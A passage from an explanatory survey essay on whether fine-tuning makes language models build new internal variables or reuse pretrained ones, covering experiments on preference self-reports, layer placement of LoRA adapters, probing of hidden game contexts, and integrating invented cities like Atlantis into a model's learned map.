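*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise some datasets, whatever prompt is trained for it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts from the range of tasks it was trained on and uses the prompt to narrow them down. If such a predictor was trained only on coins that land heads 20% or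 80% of the time, it can never predict heads with more than 80% probability, however many heads appear in the prompt. It would need new weights to predict 95%.

But frozen weights don't always limit what a trained prefix can make a model do. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov and colleagues also built a transformer in which a single trained vector can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token. The vector holds a complete table of answers, and the frozen weights look up the right entry. A later paper, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), proves that a long enough prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function.

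This complicates the frozen-model test. If the weights can act as a general interpreter, a trained vector may succeed by carrying the new content itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about which concepts the model already had. Large language models are interpreters to some extent, since they can apply a rule that first appears in a prompt. Petrov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the failures they reported came mostly from toy models, which lack the wide range of skills that a large model could combine.

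The amount of information the vectors must hold may help to separate the cases. A pointer to Paris should need no more information when the training set grows from 1,000 distances to 10,000, because the city is the same, whereas a table of answers has to grow with the number of answers it stores. Researchers could therefore train prefixes of different lengths on increasingly large training sets and see whether the length of the shortest prefix that works levels off. For a function with a short definition, it should level off early. If it kept growing while a small LoRA adapter learned the same function easily, the frozen model probably lacked the machinery to compute it.

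## When a newly learned variable becomes usable by the rest of the model

A model can learn a hidden variable well enough for the task it was trained on and still be unable to use it for anything else. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to choose sofas for a customer who hates green, without mentioning the dislike. Training might form a shared variable for the dislike, which the model can also use to choose curtains or explain its choices. Or it might form task-specific machinery that only marks down green sofas when the model is choosing a sofa. Both fit the sofa data equally well. If fine-tuning points to a concept formed in pretraining, the variable should be shared, because other parts of the model can already use that concept, but a newly constructed variable could easily start out as task-specific machinery.

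Language models often seem to store the same knowledge separately for different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested simple facts, such as a landmark's country, in six formats, including sentence completion, multiple choice and true-or-false questions. Facts a model learned in one format often failed to transfer to others, and different parameters could encode the same fact for different formats.

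Opinions show a similar split. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, paired 1,225 questions about a model's views with questions about what it would do. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, and the second is which activity a summer camp counsellor would organise. When the researchers trained models to reverse only their stated views or only their actions, the other changed little and unpredictably. They concluded that no single store of knowledge guides both. However, the models are old, and a shared belief that strongly affects one kind of answer and weakly affects the other would produce much the same results.

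### Random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) designed a cleaner test, in which a model learns preferences that could not have appeared in its pretraining data. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They rescaled the attributes to a common range, multiplied each by its weight, and had the character choose the option with the higher total.

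Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area, 40 for ceiling height, 100 for walkability, −20 for natural light and 60 for quiet. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.5 more floor area than condo B, 0.2 more ceiling height, 0.1 less walkability, the same light and 0.3 more quiet. A's score minus B's is −40 + 8 − 10 + 0 + 18 = −24, so Macbeth chooses B. The training data consisted of 50 such choices for each character and did not include the weights.

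After fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these 5,000 examples, the researchers gave each model 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights that best explained its decisions. These learned weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models to imagine making a decision as each character and report how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating the decision. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. As a rough guide, if both sets of weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reported weight had the same sign as the learned one about 68% of the time.

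The models couldn't get these answers from common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their own decisions, since they never made a choice and gave a report in the same conversation. But the training didn't completely replace the models' original preferences, so a model could score above zero by describing what was left of them. To check this, the researchers also asked the untuned models for reports, which correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

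The models also held more information about their preferences than these reports contained. When Plunkett and colleagues trained them to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training included no weights for those characters, so it must have improved the models' access to what they had already learned from the choices.

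### One cause with two effects

Accurate reports don't prove that the model has a shared variable. Training on Macbeth's choices could separately change the part of the model that makes the choices and the part that describes them. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. The intervention makes a report accurate by a path that doesn't run through the state being reported. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that causal bypassing might explain their results.

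For latent concepts, it matters whether a model's choices and reports depend on the same internal variable, which is a separate question from whether the model introspects. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a demanding standard for introspection, under which a model must represent its own internal states as such. They note that the preference reports may come from stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring. But if a model stores "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" once and uses it both to choose and to describe, the variable is shared even if the model never monitors a decision. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o's choices and reports share a variable in this way.

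### A delay between choosing and reporting

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters in every layer on the choices of 100 characters, again without any examples of reports. They then compared two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in training.

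| Correlation | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model made most of its choices in line with the random weights but could barely describe those weights. By the second checkpoint, its choices had improved modestly and its reports had become accurate. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, the model had seen about 320 choices per character by the first checkpoint and 960 by the second. The mismatch at checkpoint 1000 resembles the weak agreement between predictions and definitions in *Connecting the Dots*, so longer training might have improved those definitions too.

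Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest Qwen3 model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that common sense guided both the reports and the choices. Training then changed the choices before it changed the reports, so the match had fallen by checkpoint 1000 and improved later.

Model size seems to matter. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all reached a correlation of about 0.9 between learned and target weights, but only the largest showed signs of recovering accurate reports. Its score of 0.83 is probably better than a typical run would give, because the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings and picked the one with the best average of the two correlations after 2,000 steps.

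The delay did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 models. Across 15 training configurations and two model sizes, either both correlations rose together or the reports stayed poor. Only runs of the 31-billion-parameter version reached correlations of at least 0.9 for choices and 0.8 for reports. Every other run that learned the choices well stayed at 0.3 or below for reports. So models from both families can learn to choose without learning to report, but reports don't always catch up late in training.

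The result is less clear when the model reasons in writing. The researchers trained Qwen3 without written reasoning, but when they allowed it during testing, the model's reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training. Perhaps the model could access the weights indirectly all along, for instance by imagining a few choices and describing the pattern in them. But the score compares reports with choices, so it would also stay high if the model, when reasoning in writing, based both on common sense early in training.

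### Earlier layers

To find where the model stored the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one group of layers after another and measured the effect on choices and reports. In the later checkpoint of the 64-layer model, the effects appeared 5 or 6 layers earlier than in the first. The Gemma adapter that gave accurate reports also stored its preferences in relatively early layers. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already formed machinery for describing preferences, and that the reports became accurate once the learned weights were early enough in the network for this machinery to use them.

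The two checkpoints differ in many other ways, so a shift of a few layers is weak evidence by itself. A second experiment controlled which layers training could change. When adapters could change all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned the choices but could not report the weights. When the researchers trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. Reports scored around zero or below when only the later layers were trained, so having fewer trainable parameters doesn't explain the improvement.

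This is the best evidence that where a model learns a variable affects whether the rest of the model can use it. It may also explain why Wang and colleagues found that single-layer adapters generalised better than all-layer ones on functions and cities. With adapters in every layer, training can fit the data in late layers, where little of the model remains to use the variable. Restricting the adapters can force training to put the variable where more of the model can use it.

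The negative scores are harder to explain. After training, the reports of the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to run opposite to their choices, as did those of the 14-billion-parameter model when training could change its later layers. Reports with no information about the weights would average a correlation of zero, so some information must reach the reports, but with the wrong sign. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the smaller models form only the unfaithful kind of late-layer representation, but that doesn't explain why its effect is reversed rather than absent.

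### New characters on old checkpoints

Atkinson and colleagues next tested whether choices and reports use the same parts of the model. They froze each checkpoint and trained rank-2 adapters on it, with one new character per adapter. The two adapters in each pair had the same character, data and starting values, and differed only in their checkpoint. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters made good choices, but only the one on the later checkpoint gave accurate reports.

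They then estimated how much each component of an adapter mattered for each task. They turned the adapter up from off to full strength and, at each of seven settings, multiplied what the component adds to the activations by the slope of the loss with respect to that addition. The loss measures how far the model's output is from its output with the full adapter. The average of these products approximates the component's contribution.

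In the adapters with accurate reports, the contributions to both choices and reports peaked at layer 38. In the others, reports also depended most on layer 38, but choices depended most on layer 49. This fits the idea that reports use information from around layer 38, and that the preferences behind the other adapters' choices enter at layers too late to inform the reports. The cosine similarity between an adapter's contributions to the two tasks averaged 0.34 for adapters with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The gap was similar (0.21) in ten pairs that the researchers chose at random, without requiring good choices or a contrast in reports.

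These contributions are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the effect directly. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for choices, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and measured how much of the adapter's effect on reports returned. They also ran the reverse test, ranking matrices by their importance for reports and measuring the effect on choices. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. Those adapters are therefore unlikely to use entirely separate mechanisms for choices and reports, although a shared set of weights can still contain more than one variable.

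The method separates the two groups on average but can't reliably classify a single adapter, because the groups' similarity scores overlap. It also did poorly within a single model. Across the 100 original characters at checkpoint 1000, the correlation between task similarity and report accuracy was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an adapter with accurate reports and low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which gives true reports by an unrelated mechanism.

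The results for the new characters also suggest that fine-tuning can build on its own results. Neither checkpoint had seen these characters, and both adapters in a pair were trained on identical choices, but the model could report the new preferences only with the later checkpoint. The longer training must therefore have done more than store 100 sets of weights. It apparently changed where the model stores a new set, so that preferences learned afterwards were usable from the start. Because the researchers selected the pairs partly for this contrast, the result shows that the checkpoint can make this difference, but not how often it does.

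### Why a variable can arrive too late

Work on questions that need two lookups suggests why location would matter. To say where a singer's spouse was born without writing out any steps first, a model has to find the spouse and then find that person's birthplace. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposes that models sometimes find the first answer only after the layers that hold the second fact. When the researchers copied a later layer's activation back into an earlier layer, the model often got the answer right.

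The representation may also have the wrong form. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that when training teaches a model to output a name, the resulting representation may not work as the input to another lookup. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this problem in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts. The lower layers found the intermediate item. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own in training, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into a word, not to look anything up. Training the upper layers further on the same single facts, presented as internal activations instead of words, greatly improved the answers.

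In a third example, *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) taught 56 new concepts to models that both generate and interpret images. After learning the concepts through image generation, the models picked the right name from four options 60% of the time, up from 25%. Without the options, they were no better at producing the name than before training. They learned to produce it only when training included predicting text. A model can therefore learn a link between a concept and its name but still lack the readout needed to produce the name.

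Copying activations between layers could show whether location is also the main obstacle for learned preferences. Researchers could take an adapter that produces good choices but inaccurate reports, copy its activations from around layer 49 to around layer 38, and ask the model for a report. If the report became accurate, the only problem was that the preferences appeared in too late a layer. If the report stayed inaccurate, the preferences probably had the wrong form as well.

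### New variables or new values

Even if moving to earlier layers made the preferences reportable, it is unclear whether fine-tuning created new variables for them. It may have constructed a variable for each character's tastes in the late layers, where it affected only choices, and then moved it to earlier layers, where the mechanisms for verbal report learned in pretraining could use it. Or the model may already have had features for how much a person cares about noise or price, since novels and reviews often describe people complaining about both. Fine-tuning would then only have had to set new values of these features for each name, which would be recombining existing features.

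Experiments with simpler behaviours suggest that fine-tuning reuses features formed in pretraining. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models to take risks or to write insecure code, then asked the models to describe themselves. With only a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, the models described themselves accurately in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. Training only a steering vector worked about as well, with 100% and 87%, so the frozen models already had what they needed to describe these behaviours.

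The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one in place of the other had little effect. This rules out a single all-purpose variable for "how I behave". It is consistent with training having amplified an existing feature for risk in one case and for bad code in the other, though two newly constructed variables could also be unrelated. Risk-taking is also a familiar trait with a name, unlike Macbeth's particular mixture of five preferences about condos.

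The delay in Qwen3 is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning only changed the values of old features. If those features already fed both choices and reports, both should have improved together. At checkpoint 1000, the model was probably using something more specific, such as a direct link from differences between the options to the answer "A" or "B". Old features could still explain the later improvement in reports if training first formed a mechanism for choosing and only afterwards used the features that pretraining had prepared. The simple theory of gradient descent predicts the opposite order. Training may have followed this order because a change in a late layer has a short path to the answer, so training can fit the choices there before it finds a better route. The Gemma runs in which choices and reports improved together fit the view that training used old features from the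 start.

Probes could help decide between the two accounts. Researchers could train a probe on the original model to read how much each person values quiet from sentences such as "Macbeth can't stand noise" and "Thor hardly notices noise", then apply it to the fine-tuned model. If that probe recovered the random weights at checkpoint 3000 but not at checkpoint 1000, fine-tuning would probably have set old features to new values. If only a probe trained on the fine-tuned model could find the weights, a new variable would be more likely. The frozen-model test, using a vector trained on Macbeth's choices alone and added only at his name, would also help.

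Neither account has yet been tested broadly on what the model can do with the preferences. In these experiments, the prompts for choices and reports have the same character and the same two options, and differ mainly in whether the model has to give a choice or a set of numbers. The food questions about City 50337 were further from the training data. A comparable test would be to have the model write Macbeth's complaint to a landlord and check whether the complaint fits the preferences it learned for him.

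### Reorganising a hidden context

Fine-tuning can also make a variable more widely usable when the model already has some version of it. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models a running record of a simple game. In each round, a made-up word such as "baf" appears, and the player answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. The game has two hidden contexts, and every correct answer in one is wrong in the other. The context switches without warning after 15 to 32 rounds.

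After one mistake, a player who keeps track of the context can reverse the answers for all four words, while one who has learned four separate answers has to relearn each one. Zeng and Wang therefore measured accuracy on the first different word after the mistake, and counted a session as showing inference if that accuracy was significantly above 50%. The original models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions, compared with 76.1% after LoRA fine-tuning on records of other games with different made-up words.

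They also tested whether the models represented the context the same way in different situations. They sorted the activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and payout. A probe trained and tested on all eight conditions identified the context 75.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 86.9% afterwards. But this kind of probe can succeed even if the context is represented differently in every condition, because in thousands of dimensions a linear boundary can separate almost any four groups from the other four.

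The cross-condition test is stricter. It trains the probe on three of the four conditions in each context, tests it on the one left out of each, and averages over all 16 ways of choosing the two left out. The probe will still work if changing the context moves the activations in the same direction in the left-out conditions as in the training conditions. If the activations move in an unrelated direction, the probe will do little better than guessing. Accuracy on this test rose from 59.1% to 66.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The average cosine similarity between the changes that a switch of context produces in different conditions also rose, from 0.481 to 0.638. The models' representation of context had become more general, but the gap between 66.6% and 86.9% suggests that much of it still depended on the particular condition.

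Zeng and Wang also ran the experiment in reverse, dropping the usual language-modelling loss and training models only to make these changes more parallel. This raised the share of sessions showing inference to 43.2%, which suggests that a more general representation helps the models infer the context and is not merely a by-product of playing well. However, the training used the correct context labels to decide which changes to align, so it also gave the models information about the context that they would have to infer in ordinary fine-tuning.

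The ability to identify the context improved mainly in the middle and higher layers and hardly changed in the lower ones, whereas Qwen3's reports of its preferences improved when the preferences moved to earlier layers. This difference makes sense if a variable only has to be available before the layers that need it. A model can retrieve Macbeth's tastes soon after reading the name, but it has to work out the game's context from many earlier rounds.

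The hidden context also differs from a codename's meaning in that the prompt contains evidence for it. Just before a new word appeared, probes could already identify the context about 90% of the time, even in sessions without inference. Fine-tuning therefore reorganised a variable that the models could already compute. To run a similar test on variables stored in the weights, researchers could train a probe for how much characters value quiet, using only characters who choose hotels, and then test it on characters who choose washing machines.

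## Adding cities that pretraining never saw

GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining when it learned that City 50337 stood for Paris. A city that never appeared in pretraining is a harder case, because the model has no existing concept for its codename to point to. Fine-tuning has to give the city a position, which may or may not end up on the model's existing internal map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park studied this in small transformers that learned only the positions of cities.

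### A world of coded cities

Park took 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people and placed them on a flat map, with ten units to a degree of longitude or latitude. Each city got a random numeric code unrelated to its location. Park then used seven tasks to generate text from the map. The line "dist(c_865,c_4879)=769", for example, means two cities are 769 units apart. The other six tasks gave the area of a triangle, the angle formed by three cities, the compass direction between two, the perimeter of a group, whether one city lay inside the outline of several others, and whether two lines between cities crossed.

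The main model had six layers and vectors of 128 numbers, and trained on a million examples of each task. It read codes and answers one character at a time and was never given coordinates. Park recorded the fifth layer's activations at the end of each code and fitted a linear probe to predict the city's two coordinates. The probe's predictions for cities left out of the fitting were accurate enough to redraw the world map.

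Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. They make a clean test because pretraining contained nothing about them, but every task has a correct answer for them. They also don't contradict anything the model has learned. For example, the distance between Paris and Tokyo stays the same. A model with a proper map could therefore add the new cities without changing any old answer.

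### Angles transfer and distances do not

Each fine-tuning run used 100,000 examples of one task, each with at least one Atlantis city. Park mixed in 20,000 of the original examples to limit forgetting, and 256 examples of each task, without Atlantis, to keep the model answering all seven kinds of question. Park then tested whether the model could use the Atlantis cities in the other six tasks.

The score is 0 if the model does no better on Atlantis than before fine-tuning, and 1 if it does as well as the pretrained model does on ordinary cities. For numerical answers the scale is logarithmic, so if the error on ordinary cities is 10, reducing the error on Atlantis from 1,000 to 100 scores 0.5.

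Fine-tuning on angles substantially improved the model's answers about Atlantis on all the tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only for distances.

A lack of information can't explain this. The distance data included about 1,000 distances per new city, and three are usually enough to fix a position. Angles arguably carry less information, because enlarging a whole figure changes its distances but not its angles. When Park trained models from scratch on distances alone, a probe could also recover the cities' coordinates from the models' representations. So training on distances can produce a map, but here it did not add the new cities to an existing one.

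Park found a partial predictor of which tasks would transfer, using a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of two models' activations for the same cities, with one row per city and each column's average subtracted. The products K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each pair of cities is in each model, and

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖·‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm of K. Suppose one model places cities A, B and C at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. If another model places them in the same order with equal gaps, CKA is 1, even if its line is longer or points another way. If the second model swaps B and C, CKA falls to 0.25.

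Models trained only on distances had representations unusually dissimilar to those of other single-task models. Their activations formed thread-like shapes, while those of models trained on angles formed something more like a sheet. Park calls a task divergent if a model that learns it alone develops such dissimilar representations. The similarity between two tasks' single-task models partly predicted how much fine-tuning the seven-task model on one task would help with the other. This is surprising because the seven-task model seemed to have one map for all its tasks.

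The correlation is noisy, though, and distance is the only task that Park identified as divergent. (Models couldn't learn the crossing task by itself, so its similarity scores mean little.) With only one divergent task, it is hard to tell whether divergence matters or whether distance is unusual in some other way.

### When more data makes things worse

Park also fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks and compared each result with a "best teacher" expectation. If angle data alone raise the compass score for Atlantis to 0.8 and distance data alone raise it to 0.1, training on both should raise it to at least 0.8. Pairs that included distance tended to fall short, and every pair with a clear shortfall across tasks included it. The distance data were true and consistent with the rest, but adding them made the model worse at using the new cities. The problem remained in a model with about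 four times as many parameters, so the cause doesn't seem to be simply a lack of capacity.

To see where the model had placed the new cities, Park fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe put the new cities roughly where they belonged when the model had been trained on angles and compass directions, but it failed completely when the model had been trained on distances and perimeters. Across all the pairs of tasks, the probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when the training data included distances.

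The probe probably failed because the model had encoded the Atlantis cities' positions in a form that a probe fitted to the old cities couldn't read. When Park included Atlantis cities in the fitting, the two models' reconstructed maps looked much more alike, although in three dimensions the badly integrated cities clearly lay off the surface formed by the others. A shorter version of the study, *Divergent Tasks Harm Integration Of New Entities Via Fine-Tuning*, says only that probing "suggests" separate subspaces for new cities.

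As a control, Park trained another model with Atlantis in the pretraining data. The probe located Atlantis in that model as well as any other city, so a position in the middle of an ocean is not hard to represent. The amount of distance data doesn't explain the difference between the two models either. If the control's examples drew cities uniformly, only about 38,000 of its million distance examples included an Atlantis city, compared with 100,000 in fine-tuning. But the control learned about Atlantis from all seven tasks while its map was still forming, so the experiment can't separate the effects of early training and varied data.

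### Using a map and updating it

Park hypothesizes that a model can use a shared map to compute its answers even though gradient descent bypasses that map when the model learns something new. Training on a divergent task would then store the new cities in "hidden spaces" that only that task uses.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let m be a city's position on the shared map and h some other quantity in the activations. The compass readout uses m, and the distance readout uses m + 3h. Every old city has h = 0, so both tasks depend only on the map for those cities. A new city starts with m and h at 0 and belongs at m = 1. If training on distances changes only these two numbers, the gradient on h is three times the gradient on m, so training ends at m = 0.1 and h = 0.3. The distance readout is then correct (0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1), but the city has moved only a tenth of the way to its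 proper place on the map. Someone who had studied the old cities would not have expected this, because h did not affect the answers for them.

The example explains why distance data don't help other tasks, but not why they spoil the benefit of angle data. Adding compass examples would move m to 1 and h back to 0, since no other values fit both tasks. Real training may stop before it corrects the first shortcut, or the two tasks may push shared weights in conflicting directions. Park's evidence is correlational and doesn't identify the mechanism. A more direct test would let fine-tuning change the new cities' activations only along the directions that the old map uses. If distance data then placed Atlantis correctly and the other tasks worked, the hidden route would probably be the cause of the original failure.

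Even a model with a good map can fail to use it reliably. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) re-examined a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had tried to reconstruct its map from the routes it generated, and the result looked nothing like the real streets. But Beckmann and colleagues could identify almost every intersection from the model's activations, and when they shifted the encoded position, the next move usually fitted the new position. Most of the model's illegal moves came from interference between overlapping representations of different intersections, and this interference got worse on routes unlike those in training.

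Wrong answers about Atlantis would therefore be weak evidence that it was missing from the map. The probe errors are stronger evidence because they show that the new cities' activations don't follow the same pattern as the old cities' activations.

### An old map, a private code or a new map

Fine-tuning on angles seems to have given each Atlantis city a new point on the old map. This is recombining, because the coordinates and their readouts already existed. Fine-tuning on distances seems to have given the model a new variable for the cities that worked for one task but had no useful connection to the others. This is constructing in a narrow sense. Fine-tuning could also form a new map that represents many new places in relation to each other but is separate from the old one.

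| | Probe fitted to old places | Probe fitted to new places | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New point on the old map | Finds the new place | Finds it too | Work |
| Private code | Fails | May find a position | Fail |
| New map | Fails | Finds positions | Can work among new places once readouts connect to the map, but not between new and old places |

A private code can still be more than a list of memorised answers. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes associative memory, which looks up things that occurred together, from geometric memory, which also encodes how things that never occurred together are related. Models can learn the geometric kind even when a lookup would be simpler. The Atlantis cities form about 512,000 pairs with each other and with the old cities, and 100,000 distance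 examples can cover at most a fifth of them. If Park's test questions were a random sample, most of the model's good answers were about pairs absent from its training examples, so the private code must have had some geometry of its own.

The best candidate for a new map comes from a pretrained language model. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on distances and directions between 1,024 invented places in a 100 by 100 km square. After seeing 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances for the rest with an average error of 0.11%. A nonlinear probe located places it had not been fitted on with an average error of 1.2 km, compared with 39 km before the training. Always guessing the square's centre would give an average error of about 38 km, so the probe could recover no useful information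 about the places' locations from the original model's activations.

Later training could use these positions, which makes this one of the clearer cases of fine-tuning building on its own earlier results. Xia and colleagues taught the model routes along roads, leaving out 200 of the places, and then tested it on routes between those 200. Its routes started 5.3 km from the right place on average, compared with 49 km for a model that had skipped the distance stage. The model trained on distances never produced an exact shortest route, so it had learned roughly where the places were but not how the roads connected them.

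We can be less sure that the map itself was new. Qwen had probably learned a general way to represent positions during pretraining, as had the Llama models in which Gurnee and Tegmark found representations of latitude and longitude. Fine-tuning may have placed the invented points in that format. A probe fitted to real cities could test this, but the test would need some way to convert a local grid into coordinates on the globe.

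### Two maps that stay apart

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) divided a similar city world into the Americas and everywhere else. For some models, no pretraining example related a city in one group to a city in the other, so these models formed two separate maps. They then trained these models further on all seven tasks, using examples that mixed the two groups and so supplied the missing relations.

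To test the result, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a new task, the signed angle between two lines, using only examples from within one group, then tested them on lines that involved both groups. A model pretrained on mixed data got 40% of these questions right. A model with two maps got 9%, and later training on mixed data raised its score only to 11%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The two maps had partly blended but had not become one map. None of the 25 runs passed the threshold of 20.5%, which the researchers had set just above the best score from any model with separate maps.

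But those 25 runs came from only five pretrained models, and even ordinary pretraining often gave poor results. Yang and Park trained 278 models on mixed data, varying only the random seed. All reached a similar pretraining loss, but their scores on the new task ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 62 passed the threshold. At that rate, five ordinary models would all fail about 28% of the time, so the visible separation of the maps is an important part of the evidence. The variation also makes Park's Atlantis results, which average four seeds, less reliable than they look.

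Yang and Park did connect the two groups with a different kind of training. They penalised the difference between a two-map model's fifth-layer activations and those of a teacher that had learned from mixed data. They applied this penalty first on ordinary pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning, and the score rose from 8% to 32%. When they trained the model to copy the teacher's outputs instead, the score stayed at 8%. So the network could hold a joint map, but training on answers hadn't produced one. In Park's experiment, too, the shape of the single-task models' representations mostly settled in the first 15% or so of training, while their accuracy kept improving long afterwards.

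Yang and Park call this a loss of representational plasticity, but it may have more than one cause. Their mixed examples covered all seven tasks, including distance, so the same interference that kept Atlantis from being integrated into the map could also have kept the two halves apart. Repeating the experiment without distance data would help distinguish the effect of a rigid map from that of a divergent task.

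Some evidence suggests that these differences in representations matter in real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. Copying the late-layer activations of a strong version into a weak one raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% when a penalty pulled the model towards its own original activations. Only deep layers gave this benefit, and nobody has shown it in models close to the size of GPT-3.5.

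### Moving what is already there

Training on distance data left the new cities off the model's map. An update can also damage the map itself. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) found this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* when they tested knowledge editing, which replaces one fact by calculating a direct change to the weights. They first trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three circular orders, using facts such as which entity comes two places clockwise from another. The model's activations formed rings that matched these orders, and it could infer relations that were not stated in its training data.

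The researchers then used the editing method ROME to change single facts. When an edit replaced an entity with its immediate neighbour, accuracy on facts from an order the edit wasn't meant to affect fell by about 2 percentage points. It fell by 67 points when the replacement was two places away, and by 75 when it was three places away. In the worst cases the rings lost their shape, which the paper calls representation shattering.

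Nishi and colleagues measured the damage by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities' activations before the edit (the matrix D₀) and after it (D). They calculated distortion as ‖D − D₀‖ / ‖D₀‖. For edits that corrected the model's mistakes, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. The measure includes changes in size as well as shape, so a ring that doubled in size without changing shape would score 1. In Llama 3 8B, edits that shifted answers about the order of the months also distorted the model's ring of months and lowered its scores on a general reasoning test, and larger shifts did more harm.

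Most of these edits introduced false facts, so no consistent map could fit both the edit and the rest of what the model knew. Adding Atlantis creates no such conflict. But correcting the small model's mistakes also reduced its accuracy by about 22 points on average, so contradiction can't be the whole explanation. Editing also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which spreads many small steps over many examples and can include old data to protect what the model knows. The experiments do show how much editing a single fact can disrupt a model's other knowledge when that fact's representation is part of a larger structure.

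### Why Paris worked and Atlantis did not

Fine-tuning on distances was enough for GPT-3.5 to identify Paris behind a codename some of the time, but it kept Atlantis off a small model's internal map of cities. No experiment has compared the two cases directly, so any explanation is an inference. Most likely, Paris already had a representation with its own readouts, which the codename could use. Atlantis was placed in empty ocean, where no readout had ever received activations for a city, and none of the existing cities had a representation that gradient descent could reuse for it.

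How each model learned distances in pretraining could also matter. Park's model was trained on a million distance examples, a seventh of its data, and may have formed special machinery for them. GPT-3.5's pretraining included distances in ordinary text, alongside countries, climates and journeys, so it may estimate them from more general knowledge about places. In that case, distance might not be a divergent task for GPT-3.5. The Locations data also included compass directions, but adding those is unlikely to be enough by itself, since pairing distances with other tasks didn't solve the problem in the small model.

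The contrast is also less sharp than it first appears. GPT-3.5 had to name a famous city, which it could get right even if its estimate of the position was far off, and it often failed. In *Connecting the Dots*, the training data left out distances to cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, and the fine-tuned models were worse at predicting those distances. If the model had simply treated City 50337 as Paris, it should have known that Brussels was close. Treutlein and colleagues think the models probably had trouble giving answers outside the range they had practised, but the models would show the same weakness if their representation of City 50337 were partly separate from what they knew about Paris.

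Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would give a second code to a city already on the small model's map, then fine-tune on distances alone. If the new code acquired the city's existing position and worked in all seven tasks, the existing representation would explain the difference. If it stayed off the map, the cause would be either distance data or small models.

The other would give a large model distances to an invented island in the mid-Atlantic, then ask about its time zone, nearest coast and climate. The island has no real name for the model to recover, so good answers would have to come from the island's position. Researchers could then apply a probe fitted to real cities and check whether it places the island in the ocean.

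## What the poor learning of new facts shows

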